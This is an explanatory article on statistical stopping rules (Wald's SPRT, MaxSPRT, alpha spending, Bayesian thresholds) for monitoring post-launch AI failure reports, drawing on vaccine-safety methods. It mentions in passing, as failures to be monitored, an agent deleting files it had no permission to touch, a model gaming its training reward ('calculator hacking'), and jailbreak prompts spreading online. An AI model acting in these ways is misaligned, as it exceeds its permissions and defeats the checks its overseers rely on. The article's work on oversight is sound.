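# Sequential monitoring and rollback rules for AI failures reported after launch

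## Why repeated checks on failure reports need a stopping rule

Sequential monitoring means checking data repeatedly as they arrive and deciding at each check whether to act or keep waiting. After a company releases an AI model, the data are reports of serious failures, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to self-harm or an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch. Some reports will come in however good the model is, because it has so many users. At each check, someone at the company or at a regulator has to decide, from the reports so far, whether to impose a restriction (a limit on who may use the model, how much, or for what), order a rollback (replacing the model with an earlier version), or leave the model running until the next check.

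Rolling back an acceptable model takes a better product away from users and may bring back faults that the new version had fixed, while waiting on a bad one lets the harm continue. Vaccine regulators face the same choice, and vaccine researchers have adapted statistical rules for it from wartime weapons testing. Planned monitoring of any kind is still uncommon for AI, even in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

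### Counting failures against an expectation

Suppose a chatbot holds 1 million conversations a day. Conversations are its *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. A vaccine's exposure would be measured in doses and a driverless car's in miles. The *baseline rate* is the failure rate per unit of exposure that the company expects if the new model is acceptable, here 2 serious failures per million conversations. The *expected count*, μ, is exposure times the baseline rate, which is 2 after one day and 14 after a week. The *rate ratio*, RR, is the actual failure rate divided by the baseline rate. The company has decided that an RR of 2, or 4 serious failures per million conversations, would justify a rollback. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Assume for now that the company also detects every failure, which no real monitoring system does.

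Vaccine safety monitors calculate expected counts the same way. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) monitored a new meningitis vaccine for cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. They took a background rate of 1.4 cases per 100,000 people per year, scaled it to the 42 days after each injection, and multiplied it by the 119,972 doses given, which yielded an expected count of 0.18 cases.

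The actual count will scatter around the expected one. If failures occur independently and each conversation has a tiny chance of producing one, the number of failures so far, N, follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-RR\,\mu}\,(RR\,\mu)^n}{n!}$$

N then averages μ for an acceptable model (RR = 1) and 2μ for one that fails twice as often. The scatter is wide when counts are small. An acceptable chatbot in the example averages 2 failures a day, yet it will produce 4 or more on about 14% of days, roughly once a week. That is the daily average of the model the company would want to roll back. (Independence is itself a generous assumption. If a prompt that defeats the safeguards spreads through a forum, failures arrive in bunches, and thresholds computed from the Poisson formula will go off too often.)

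An *alarm* occurs when a monitoring statistic, in the simplest case the count itself, crosses its threshold. A *false alarm* is one that occurs while the failure rate is acceptable. The *time to alarm* is the interval from the start of an excess risk to the alarm, measured in days or in exposure. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the time to alarm.

### Why testing before launch cannot settle the rate

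Testing before release can't replace monitoring for rare failures, because the test would have to be too big. A single test of 7 million conversations, with an alarm at 21 or more failures, would work reasonably well. By the Poisson formula, an acceptable model would set off the alarm 4.8% of the time, and a model with twice the failure rate would set it off about 93% of the time. With only 100,000 conversations, the expected counts fall to 0.2 and 0.4. The most likely result is then no failures, with a probability of 82% for the acceptable model and 67% for the bad one, so a clean result is very weak evidence of which model the company has.

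Actual evaluation sets are usually smaller still. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), they typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To extrapolate from a small test set, the paper estimates how likely each query is to draw out a bad answer, tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test set grows, and projects the trend to larger numbers of queries. When it forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

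In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured in use. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured at 35.2. They traced most of that error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so better engineering may reduce it.

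Both methods are useful for setting a baseline rate, but the decision in the running example depends on a factor of two, and neither method is reliably that accurate. Sample size also limits how rare a failure a rehearsal can detect. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their threshold of detectable incidence at about 0.003%, or 30 per million, fifteen times the baseline rate in the example.

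Vaccine trials have the same limit. Lieu and colleagues write that rare but serious reactions are often "nearly impossible to detect in prelicensure studies". The standard example is RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine first given to American infants in late 1998. By July 1999, doctors and parents had reported cases of intussusception, a dangerous bowel obstruction. Later studies found that the risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times that of unvaccinated infants. According to Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the vaccine left the market.

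### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

The exposure problem disappears after launch, because the chatbot gets through 7 million conversations in a week. The company could run the test described above on live traffic and look at the results once, on the seventh day. But if the true rate were 20 serious failures per million conversations instead of 4, waiting out the week would mean about 140 of them, and the excess would have been obvious on the first day. No responsible team would leave the reports unread for that long. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) also includes a guideline that monitoring should be continuous from deployment to decommissioning.

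Repeatedly checking failure reports with an ordinary significance test raises the false-alarm rate above the level set for the test. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing were wrong. It rejects the hypothesis that nothing is wrong when the p-value is below a set level, usually 5%. That level is the false-alarm rate for a single test. If someone tests every day and acts on the first p-value below 5%, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A random cluster of failures in the first week can then trigger a rollback, even if the count would have returned to normal by the third.

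Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and Beverley Rowe worked out the size of the effect in 1969. By their classic figures, a 5% test gives a false alarm about 14% of the time over 5 looks and 19% over 10. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, prints the same two values in a longer table for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. There the rate is 8% after only 2 looks, 25% after 20, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited looks it reaches 100%. A new simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) put the rate for 100 looks at 37.6%. (Readers may meet a different number in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting clinical trials, which attaches 19% to five interim analyses. In Pocock's table that is the figure for ten.)

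Software companies have made the same mistake in A/B tests, where they show two versions of a product to different users and check the results as they come in. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated this practice and found false-alarm rates more than twice the nominal level by 10,000 observations.

These figures need some adjustment for rare failures because counts are whole numbers. On the chatbot's first day, the probability of 5 or more failures under the baseline rate is 5.3%, just too high for a 5% test. The threshold therefore has to be 6, which lowers the false-alarm rate of that single look to 1.7%. The table below shows five daily looks at the running total for an acceptable model, computed from the Poisson formula.

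| Day | Expected count so far | Total that triggers the alarm | False-alarm chance of this look alone | Chance of a false alarm by this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 11 | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 14 | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 10 | 16 | 4.9% | 8.4% |

So the company's false-alarm rate passes the intended 5% on the third day and reaches 8.4% after five looks, compared with 14% in the classic figures. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* shows a similar gap after 10 looks, with a rate of 5.5% for yes-or-no outcomes and 19.4% for continuous measurements. But the yes-or-no rate climbs to 22.7% by 100 looks, which a company that checks its chatbot daily reaches in a little over three months.

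Testing each day's count separately, as a simple dashboard might, is worse. With the threshold at 6 failures in a day, an acceptable model has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and is nearly certain to have one within a year.

### Fixing the rule in advance

The remedy is to write a *stopping rule* before the data arrive, specifying which statistic the monitors will compute, what threshold will count as an alarm and how long the monitoring will last. The threshold must control the false-alarm rate across the whole series of looks. Pocock gives the simplest version, which uses the same stricter significance level at every look. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test must use a level of 1.58% for 5 looks or 1.06% for 10.

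Pocock applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned looks. At the last look, the difference had a p-value below 5%, which an unwary reader would have taken for a finding, but not below the 1.58% his rule required, so Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive. Such rules were rare at the time. In a survey of cancer trials that Pocock reports, 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

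The stricter level makes the check less sensitive. On the chatbot's fifth day, it raises the threshold from 16 failures to 18, and the chance that the check detects a doubled failure rate falls from 84% to 70%. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of false alarms and delayed detection, which *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) says should guide the choice of method for monitoring AI in general.

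Pocock's correction also requires monitors to say in advance how many looks they will take, which is a bigger limitation after a launch than in a trial. A clinical trial has a planned end and a committee that meets a few times a year. A deployed model has neither, and its monitors may want to look every hour during a bad week, so they need a rule that remains valid under very frequent looks.

Work on such rules began in the Second World War. An American general told W. Allen Wallis, who ran a group of wartime statisticians at Columbia University, that an experienced observer could often judge new ordnance long before a test had fired its thousands of rounds, and asked for a mechanical rule that would do the same. Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the idea, then handed it to their colleague Abraham Wald, who at first expected nothing to come of it, according to Wallis's recollections in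 Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). In 1943 Wald found a general solution, the sequential probability ratio test. The US government kept his report secret until after the war, but sent a copy in confidence to British statisticians inspecting munitions. One of them was Armitage, who later brought sequential methods to clinical trials and recalls the episode in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* (2013). Vaccine monitoring adopted these methods much later. After RotaShield and the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, US agencies wanted warnings in near real time. Researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health plans had already built a trial system in 2003 that replayed old records week by week as if they were arriving live, and in 2005 their joint project, the Vaccine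 Safety Datalink, made such monitoring routine. Weekly checks are now common. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 such vaccine studies published between 2018 and mid-2024, ten of which tested their data every week.

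## Likelihood-ratio tests for accumulating failure counts

Wald's sequential probability ratio test uses a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as probable the observed data are under one hypothesis as under another. For the chatbot, the hypotheses are that the new model fails at the baseline rate (RR = 1) or at twice that rate (RR = 2). Four failures on the first day are 2.2 times as probable under the doubled rate, which is very weak evidence for it, while eight failures are 35 times as probable.

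### Wald's test for two fixed rates

To get the ratio for any count, divide the Poisson probability of N failures under the higher rate by their probability under the baseline. Most terms cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is

$$\text{LLR} = N\ln(RR) - (RR-1)\,\mu$$

When the test compares twice the baseline failure rate (RR = 2) with the baseline rate, each failure raises the log likelihood ratio by 0.69, and exposure lowers it by 1 for every failure expected at the baseline rate. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a review of drug-safety methods, sets up the test the same way for side effects.

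Before starting, the company chooses two error rates: α, the probability of a false alarm, and β, the probability of clearing a model whose failure rate really has doubled. Wald's rule then has two boundaries:

$$\text{alarm if } \text{LLR} \ge \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{clear the model if } \text{LLR} \le \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

Between the boundaries, monitoring continues. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, the boundaries are 2.89 and −2.25. In other words, an alarm requires data 18 times as probable under the doubled rate, and clearing the model requires data 9.5 times as probable under the baseline. Solving for N turns both conditions into straight lines that anyone can check against a running total:

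$$\text{alarm if } N \ge 4.17 + 1.44\,\mu, \qquad \text{clear if } N \le 1.44\,\mu - 3.25$$

The test therefore raises the alarm if there are at least 8 failures on the first day, 10 in total by the second or 13 by the third. It clears the model if the total is 5 or fewer by the third day.

The rule tolerates hourly looks, unlike the 5% test, and the reason is short. Take every possible sequence of failures that ends in an alarm. Each one is at least 18 times as probable under the doubled rate as under the baseline. Under the doubled rate their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so under the baseline they can't add up to more than 1/18, or 5.6%. The number of looks does not enter into it. (The bound is slightly above 5% because Wald's boundaries are approximations. A company that needs a strict 5% can require a ratio of 20 instead of 18, which raises the alarm line by about a sixth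 of a failure.)

If the failure rate has doubled, the test takes an average of about 3 days to reach a decision. Two failures arrive for every one expected, so the log likelihood ratio rises by 2 × 0.693 − 1 = 0.386 per expected failure. It ends near 2.89 in 90% of cases and near −2.25 in the other 10%, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.386 gives 6.2 expected failures, or about 3 days of traffic. An acceptable model takes slightly longer to clear, about 3.2 days. These figures assume continuous monitoring and ignore that the last failure usually pushes the statistic slightly past the boundary, so a team that checks once a day will probably wait somewhat longer.

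Individual runs can also last much longer than the average, but they do end eventually. The probability that the test is still running shrinks at least geometrically with the number of observations, according to a lemma in lecture notes from the LTCC, a British training programme for doctoral students in mathematics.

### What the optimality theorem covers

The seven-day test from the running example had similar error rates, but it always took seven days. Wald's test takes less than half that time on average. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that among all tests whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test, Wald's needs the fewest observations on average, whether the baseline hypothesis or the alternative is true.

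The theorem covers only two exact rates, not the rates between them. It also requires independent observations from a single unchanging distribution, according to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*. For the chatbot, an observation could be a block of a thousand conversations, if every block has the same chance of failures and no block influences the next. Failures that arrive in bunches would violate both conditions.

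The theorem also doesn't cover a model whose true rate lies between the two hypotheses, where other tests can be faster. At an RR of 1.44, the statistic's upward and downward movements cancel out on average, so it crosses one boundary or the other by chance. This takes about 4.7 days on average, by the same kind of approximation.

### What happens if the chosen rate ratio is wrong

Someone has to choose the RR in the formula before the data arrive. This is reasonable in a munitions factory, where a buyer can specify the defect rate that makes a batch unacceptable. After a launch, nobody knows how bad the new model might be. The Vaccine Safety Datalink had the same difficulty when it borrowed Wald's test, which Davis describes as a method industry used to monitor its processes. Lieu and colleagues warn that a poor choice of RR can delay the alarm or prevent it altogether.

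Suppose the company worries mainly about disasters and sets RR = 10. The alarm line becomes N ≥ 1.26 + 3.91μ, and the test clears the model if N ≤ 3.91μ − 0.98. On the first day, it clears the model at 6 failures or fewer. A model with a doubled failure rate averages 4 failures a day, so it has an 89% chance of having 6 or fewer by the first evening. The likelihood ratio is correct, because the data are more probable under the baseline than under a tenfold rate, but the test compares the wrong pair of hypotheses. With this setting, any model that fails less than 3.9 times as often as the baseline will drift towards clearance.

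Setting RR too low is a milder problem, but it can delay the alarm. At RR = 1.2, each failure adds so little to the statistic that the test cannot raise an alarm before the 16th, however fast failures arrive. A model with ten times the baseline failure rate would run for most of a day before the alarm, whereas a test designed for that rate would take a few hours.

Wald's formula could still suit the running example, because the company has said that a doubled rate would justify a rollback. But a single preset ratio does not serve all of the company's purposes well, since the company would also like to know quickly about a tenfold increase and might want to restrict the model at an RR of 1.5.

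### The maximized test

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, for vaccine monitoring and published the full method in 2011. Instead of fixing RR, it uses whichever value above 1 makes the observed count most probable. That value is N/μ, the observed count divided by the expected one. Substituting it into Wald's formula gives

$$\text{LLR} = N\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{\mu}\right) - (N-\mu) \quad \text{for } N > \mu$$

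and zero otherwise. If the chatbot has 20 failures by the fifth day against an expected 10, the statistic is 20 × 0.693 − 10 = 3.86.

Wald's boundary no longer works for this statistic, because his argument relied on a single alternative hypothesis whose probabilities add up to at most 1, and the maximized test switches to a new alternative every time the data change. If monitoring never ended, an acceptable model would eventually cross any fixed threshold. The company therefore has to limit surveillance to a length T, measured in expected failures. If there has been no alarm by the time μ reaches T, surveillance ends. The test has no lower boundary, so an acceptable model is normally monitored for the whole period.

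The alarm threshold, called the *critical value*, depends on T and α. It has no simple formula, but Kulldorff and Silva (2017) list exact values for a 5% false-alarm rate in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*. In the basic version, these values rise slowly with the length of surveillance, from 2.85 at T = 1 to 3.47 at T = 10, 3.95 at T = 100 and 4.32 at T = 1,000.

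For the chatbot, T = 50 means 25 days of traffic. The table below compares the resulting alarm totals with those of Wald's test for RR = 2. The table uses a critical value of 3.46, which applies when an alarm also requires at least 4 failures.

| Day | Expected count | Wald: clear at or below | Wald: alarm at | MaxSPRT: alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 | 11 |
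| 3 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 14 | 28 | 37 | 45 | 44 |
| 25 | 50 | 68 | 77 | 70 |

The thresholds are almost the same for two weeks. By day 25 they have separated, because Wald's line keeps asking whether the rate has doubled, while the maximized test can respond to a smaller excess that has lasted for weeks. A model with an RR of 1.5 would average 75 failures by then, which is above 70 but below 77. (Wald's test would usually have stopped long before, quite possibly by clearing the model.)

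How well the test works depends on the length of surveillance. Kulldorff and Silva calculated its *power*, the chance of an alarm before T when the excess is real, and the average time to alarm in the runs that have one. At 2 expected failures a day, their results for a version requiring at least 3 failures translate as follows:

| True rate ratio | 10 days (T = 20) | 25 days (T = 50) | 50 days (T = 100) |
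|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 49%, 4.3 days | 83%, 9.9 days | 98%, 14.3 days |
| 2 | 94%, 3.3 days | 100%, 4.2 days | 100%, 4.4 days |
| 3 | 100%, 1.3 days | 100%, 1.4 days | 100%, 1.4 days |
| 4 | 100%, 0.7 days | 100%, 0.7 days | 100%, 0.8 days |

So when the model is bad, leaving RR open makes little difference to the test's performance. The ten-day version finds a doubled rate 94% of the time and takes 3.3 days on average, close to Wald's 3. It also responds within a day to a quadrupled rate, even if nobody planned for one. The main drawback is that acceptable models stay under surveillance for ten days, when Wald's test would have cleared them in about three. Kulldorff and Silva consider the longer surveillance worthwhile. A longer clinical trial means recruiting more patients, but a surveillance system that is already running can continue for a few more months at little expense, and everyone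 using the product benefits from an earlier alarm. The same reasoning seems to apply to a deployed chatbot, as long as classifying the reports is cheap. If each report needs a long expert investigation, the extra weeks cost more.

Lieu and colleagues give two examples of how the statistic behaves on real data. One comes from their monitoring of the meningitis vaccine, which also tracked thrombocytopenia, a shortage of blood platelets. A single case in week 12 raised the log likelihood ratio to 1.58, and it fell as doses accumulated without further cases. A second case in week 12 would have raised it to 4.45, above the critical value of 2.86. By week 106 there had actually been 2 cases, against 0.73 expected, and the statistic was 0.74.

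The other example applied the test to old RotaShield records. With a limit of 5 expected cases and a critical value of 3.3, the test would have raised an alarm in May 1999, after 16 weeks. Reports from doctors and parents were first attracting attention at about that time, so the test would not have gained much time. The analysts also knew in advance which condition to look for, and the test can only monitor outcomes that somebody has thought to count.

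MaxSPRT has become the usual choice in vaccine safety monitoring. *Vaccine safety surveillance with self-controlled study designs* (Nieminen, 2017) mentions its use in the United States, Britain, Taiwan and New Zealand. Of the 18 recent vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed, 61% used some form of MaxSPRT. The binomial version compares failures in two groups instead of using an expected count.

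### Requiring a minimum number of failures

The basic version can raise an alarm on a single failure. After the chatbot's first 5,000 conversations, about seven minutes of traffic, μ is 0.01, so one failure gives a statistic of ln(100) − 0.99, or about 3.6. If the company had planned five days of surveillance (T = 10), the critical value would be 3.47 and that failure would raise an alarm. With T = 50 the critical value is 3.82, and a single failure would raise an alarm only if it occurred within the first six minutes.

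The alarm is mathematically correct, since a failure that early is improbable under the baseline. But few people would want to withdraw a product over one event, and some vaccine monitors have ignored alarms until they had two or three cases. Kulldorff and Silva point out that this wastes part of the false-alarm allowance. The critical value already accounts for the risk of very early false alarms, so if monitors rule those out, they can lower it for the rest of the surveillance and still keep the overall false-alarm risk at 5%. With T = 50, requiring at least 4 failures reduces the critical value from 3.82 to 3.46. Four failures in the chatbot's first nine hours would then trigger an alarm.

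One might expect a minimum to slow the test down. For moderate excesses it does the opposite, because the lower threshold saves more time later on than the minimum costs at the start. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the effect for a doubled rate with T = 20, which is ten days for the chatbot:

| Minimum number of failures | Power | Average time to alarm, in expected failures | In days for the chatbot |
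|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 6.96 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 93.6% | 6.62 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 94.8% | 6.57 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 6.96 | 3.5 |

The gain is about four hours, which Kulldorff and Silva call modest, but it has no drawback. A high minimum delays the alarm when the product is very bad. At four times the baseline rate, raising the minimum from 3 to 10 lengthens the average time to alarm from about 16 hours to 30. To compare the options fairly, Kulldorff and Silva adjusted the length of surveillance so that each version had a 95% chance of detecting an RR of 1.5. The minimum that gave the fastest alarm was then 10 failures if the true RR was 1.5, 6 if it was 2, 3 if it was 3 and 2 if it was 4. They recommend a minimum between 3 and 6, or 4 for anyone who wants a single number. Yih, Zichittella and colleagues (2015), in *Accessing the Freshest Feasible Data for Conducting Active Influenza Vaccine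 Safety Surveillance*, required 3 when they compared current cases with historical rates in a pilot project for the US Food and Drug Administration.

Kulldorff and Silva also examined leaving the test off after launch until the numbers settle down, which works much less well. If monitors with T = 50 wait until the expected count reaches 10, which takes five days for the chatbot, a model with four times the baseline failure rate runs for all five days. Without the delay, the average time to alarm would be about 18 hours. They conclude that monitors should not postpone the start on purpose. If a delay is unavoidable, for instance because the reporting system isn't ready, monitors should use the lower critical values calculated for a late start.

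### When the baseline itself is uncertain

Wald's test and the basic MaxSPRT both treat the expected count as exact, but the company has to estimate the baseline rate, probably from the model it is replacing. Suppose the baseline of 2 failures per million comes from 20 failures in 10 million conversations with the old model. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 1.2 to 3.1 per million. If the old model's true rate was 3 per million, a new model with the same rate will fail at 1.5 times the estimated baseline. According to the power table above, the 25-day test would raise a false alarm against that model 83% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%.

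In *A conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test for pharmacovigilance* (2010), Li and Kulldorff dealt with this by treating the historical count as data with its own random scatter. Write c for the number of historical failures, V for the exposure in which they occurred, and P for the new model's exposure so far. The conditional test compares the hypothesis that the two periods have different failure rates with the hypothesis that they share one:

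$$\text{LLR} = c\,\ln\frac{c\,(V+P)}{V\,(c+N)} + N\ln\frac{N\,(V+P)}{P\,(c+N)}$$

when the new rate is the higher one, and zero otherwise. Take the earlier case of 20 failures in the chatbot's first 5 million conversations. With an exactly known baseline, the statistic was 3.86. With a baseline estimated from 20 failures in 10 million conversations, it drops to 2.36, because the old model may simply have had a lucky period. If the history consisted of 200 failures in 100 million conversations, the statistic would be 3.63, and the uncertainty would hardly matter.

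As a rule of thumb, Yih and colleagues switched to the conditional test whenever the historical data held fewer than five times as many cases as the surveillance limit. For the chatbot with T = 50, the basic test would need 250 past failures, or a little over four months of the old model's traffic. A company that replaces its models every few months may not have that much data, and it will have even less for a kind of failure it has only recently begun to record.

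The conditional test has its own critical values, and its surveillance limit counts observed failures instead of expected ones. A model that fails more often reaches this limit sooner, which could end surveillance too early. To allow for a doubled rate, Yih and colleagues set their limit at twice the number of cases they expected. The conditional test corrects only for chance variation in the historical count. If the old model's users behaved differently, or the company has since become better at finding failures, the baseline will be wrong however many past failures it includes.

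### Looking in batches

Kulldorff and Silva's critical values assume that monitors check the statistic continuously. If the chatbot's team checks only once a day, it will miss some brief crossings of the threshold, so the true false-alarm rate will be below 5% and the threshold slightly stricter than necessary. A team that knows its schedule can calculate a lower threshold. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, this critical value depends on α, the number of looks and the expected sample size at each look.

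A more flexible method is *alpha spending*, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced for clinical trials in 1983. The plan sets an overall false-alarm probability and specifies how much of it monitors may have used by each level of exposure. At each look, they choose the lowest threshold that keeps the cumulative false-alarm probability within that limit. Because counts are whole numbers, they can rarely reach the limit exactly, and any unused probability carries forward.

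Here is the calculation for five daily looks at the chatbot, releasing 1 percentage point of the 5% budget each day:

| Day | Expected count so far | Budget released so far | Total that triggers the alarm | Chance of a false alarm by this day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1% | 7 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 2% | 10 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 6 | 3% | 12 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 8 | 4% | 15 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 10 | 5% | 17 | 4.3% |

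Every threshold is one failure higher than in the unadjusted 5% test, which lowers the five-day false-alarm rate from 8.4% to 4.3%. Sensitivity falls slightly. A model with a doubled failure rate has a 78% chance of being at or above the threshold on the fifth day, compared with 84% in the unadjusted test.

If the team skips the second day, the third day's allowance is still 3%, and none of the budget is lost. The team can add a look, as long as the reason isn't that the latest count seems alarming. It can also release more of the budget at the start, which lowers the early thresholds and catches gross failures sooner but makes later thresholds stricter. Silva, Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *Alpha spending for historical versus surveillance Poisson data with CMaxSPRT*, extended alpha spending to the conditional test, which until then had mostly used a constant threshold. They offer a rule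 of thumb for the spending shape that minimises the expected time to alarm.

Testing in batches delays detection because no alarm can occur between tests, and longer batches delay it more. According to the LTCC notes, however, testing in groups often keeps most of the efficiency of testing after every observation. Fewer tests also give more power for the same length of surveillance, because there are fewer chances of a false alarm to correct for. Yih and colleagues chose continuous testing for frequently updated data because it finds problems earlier at the same false-alarm rate and power. For a chatbot with 2 expected failures a day, daily batches are probably adequate. Monthly batches, as in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, would let a tenfold failure rate continue for weeks.

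A team also has to keep counting the false-alarm budget it has already spent, even after earlier failure counts are corrected. Silva and Maro (2026), in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, report that some monitoring teams restarted their spending plan from zero when earlier counts proved wrong. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An AI company could easily make the same mistake if a review reclassified some of last week's failures and the team decided to begin again with clean data.

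### When the schedule turns out wrong

MaxSPRT and alpha spending both depend on a surveillance length set in advance, but a company may not know how long its model will be in use. A competitor's launch could shorten that time, or a delayed successor could extend it by months.

*Bayesian Safety Surveillance with Adaptive Bias Correction* (Bu, Schuemie and colleagues, 2023) simulated 500 runs of monitoring data for a vaccine that had no effect on the outcome, with 24 monthly looks and 10 expected events between looks. It then applied the Poisson MaxSPRT to the same data under three plans, each with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

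| Planned number of looks | What happened | False-alarm rate after 24 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Surveillance ran as planned | 4.6% |
| 12 | The monitors carried on past the planned end | 6.6% |
| 36 | The data ran out early | 4.0% |

The 12-look plan had a lower critical value, which was right for one year of monitoring but too lenient for two. The 36-look plan's critical value was too strict, so it left part of the false-alarm allowance unused and made the test less likely to catch a real problem.

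The direction of these effects is certain because the critical value rises with the planned length, but their size is less certain. With 500 runs, an estimate near 5% has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, and the gap between 4.6% and 6.6% is ten runs. Doubling the length of surveillance without permission was a mistake, but much less damaging than having no stopping rule.

A company unsure how long its model will last can also plan for a longer surveillance period than seems necessary, with little delay in detection. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, extending the chatbot's surveillance from 25 days to 100 raises the average time to detect a doubled rate from 4.2 days to 4.6. The company still has to pick a limit, and it can't extend that limit later without exceeding its false-alarm rate. Bu and colleagues regard this rigidity as a basic defect of the method and propose instead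 a threshold on the posterior probability of harm, which needs no schedule.

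## Bayesian alarm thresholds and repeated looks

Bu and colleagues propose a threshold based on Bayesian statistics, which gives the unknown rate ratio (RR) a probability distribution. Before launch, the monitors write down a *prior*, a distribution that expresses what they believe about RR. Each new count updates that distribution. Unlike a p-value, the result is a *posterior probability*, such as a 97% probability that the new model fails more often than the baseline.

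### Updating a belief about the failure rate

The usual prior for a rate like this is a gamma distribution, Gamma(a, b), which has mean a/b and variance a/b². Its density is proportional to $RR^{a-1}e^{-b\,RR}$. The Poisson probability of N failures, read as a function of RR, is proportional to $RR^{N}e^{-\mu\,RR}$. Multiplying them gives another gamma density:

$$RR \sim \text{Gamma}(a,\,b) \quad\longrightarrow\quad RR \mid N \sim \text{Gamma}(a+N,\; b+\mu)$$

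The update adds the observed failures to the prior's first number, *a*, and the expected failures to its second, *b*. The prior therefore works like earlier data in which the monitors saw *a* failures when they expected *b*.

This example compares two priors for the chatbot, both with a mean RR of 1. The diffuse prior, Gamma(1, 1), has as much weight as half a day of traffic and gives a 14% chance that the failure rate has at least doubled. The sceptical prior, Gamma(10, 10), has as much weight as five normal days and puts that chance at 0.5%. The table shows the posterior probability that RR is above 1 if the new model has 4, 5, 3, 4 and 4 failures on its first five days.

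| Day | Expected count so far | Failures so far | Diffuse prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 81.5% | 68.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 96.8% | 88.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 99.5% | 97.8% |

The simplest Bayesian rule raises an alarm when this probability passes a threshold. According to Bu and colleagues, earlier work has commonly used 0.8, 0.9 or 0.95. At 0.95, the diffuse prior leads to an alarm on the second day and the sceptical prior on the fourth, with 7 more failures in between. Both priors are applied to the same data, so the delay comes entirely from the choice of prior. The prior's effect fades as failures accumulate, so it is largest in the first days, when a quick decision would prevent the most harm.

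An RR above 1 is also a low bar for a rollback. On the fifth day, the diffuse prior gives a 99.5% probability that the new model is worse than the baseline but only an 84% probability that it is at least 1.5 times as bad. The company can set its alarm on either probability. The choice of probability and threshold depends on how harmful each of the two errors would be.

### Alarms based on the Bayes factor

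The other common rule uses the *Bayes factor*. This is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, except that it averages over a prior for the unknown rate instead of fixing one alternative. It turns prior odds into posterior odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{worse}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{baseline}\mid\text{data})} = \text{BF}\times\frac{P(\text{worse})}{P(\text{baseline})}$$

Here "baseline" means an RR of exactly 1. For "worse", take the diffuse prior and keep only the part above 1, so that an unusually safe model can't set off the alarm. What remains has a mean RR of 2, and the average works out to a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell:

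$$\text{BF} = \frac{P(X\le N)}{(1+\mu)\,P(X=N)}, \qquad X\sim\text{Poisson}(1+\mu)$$

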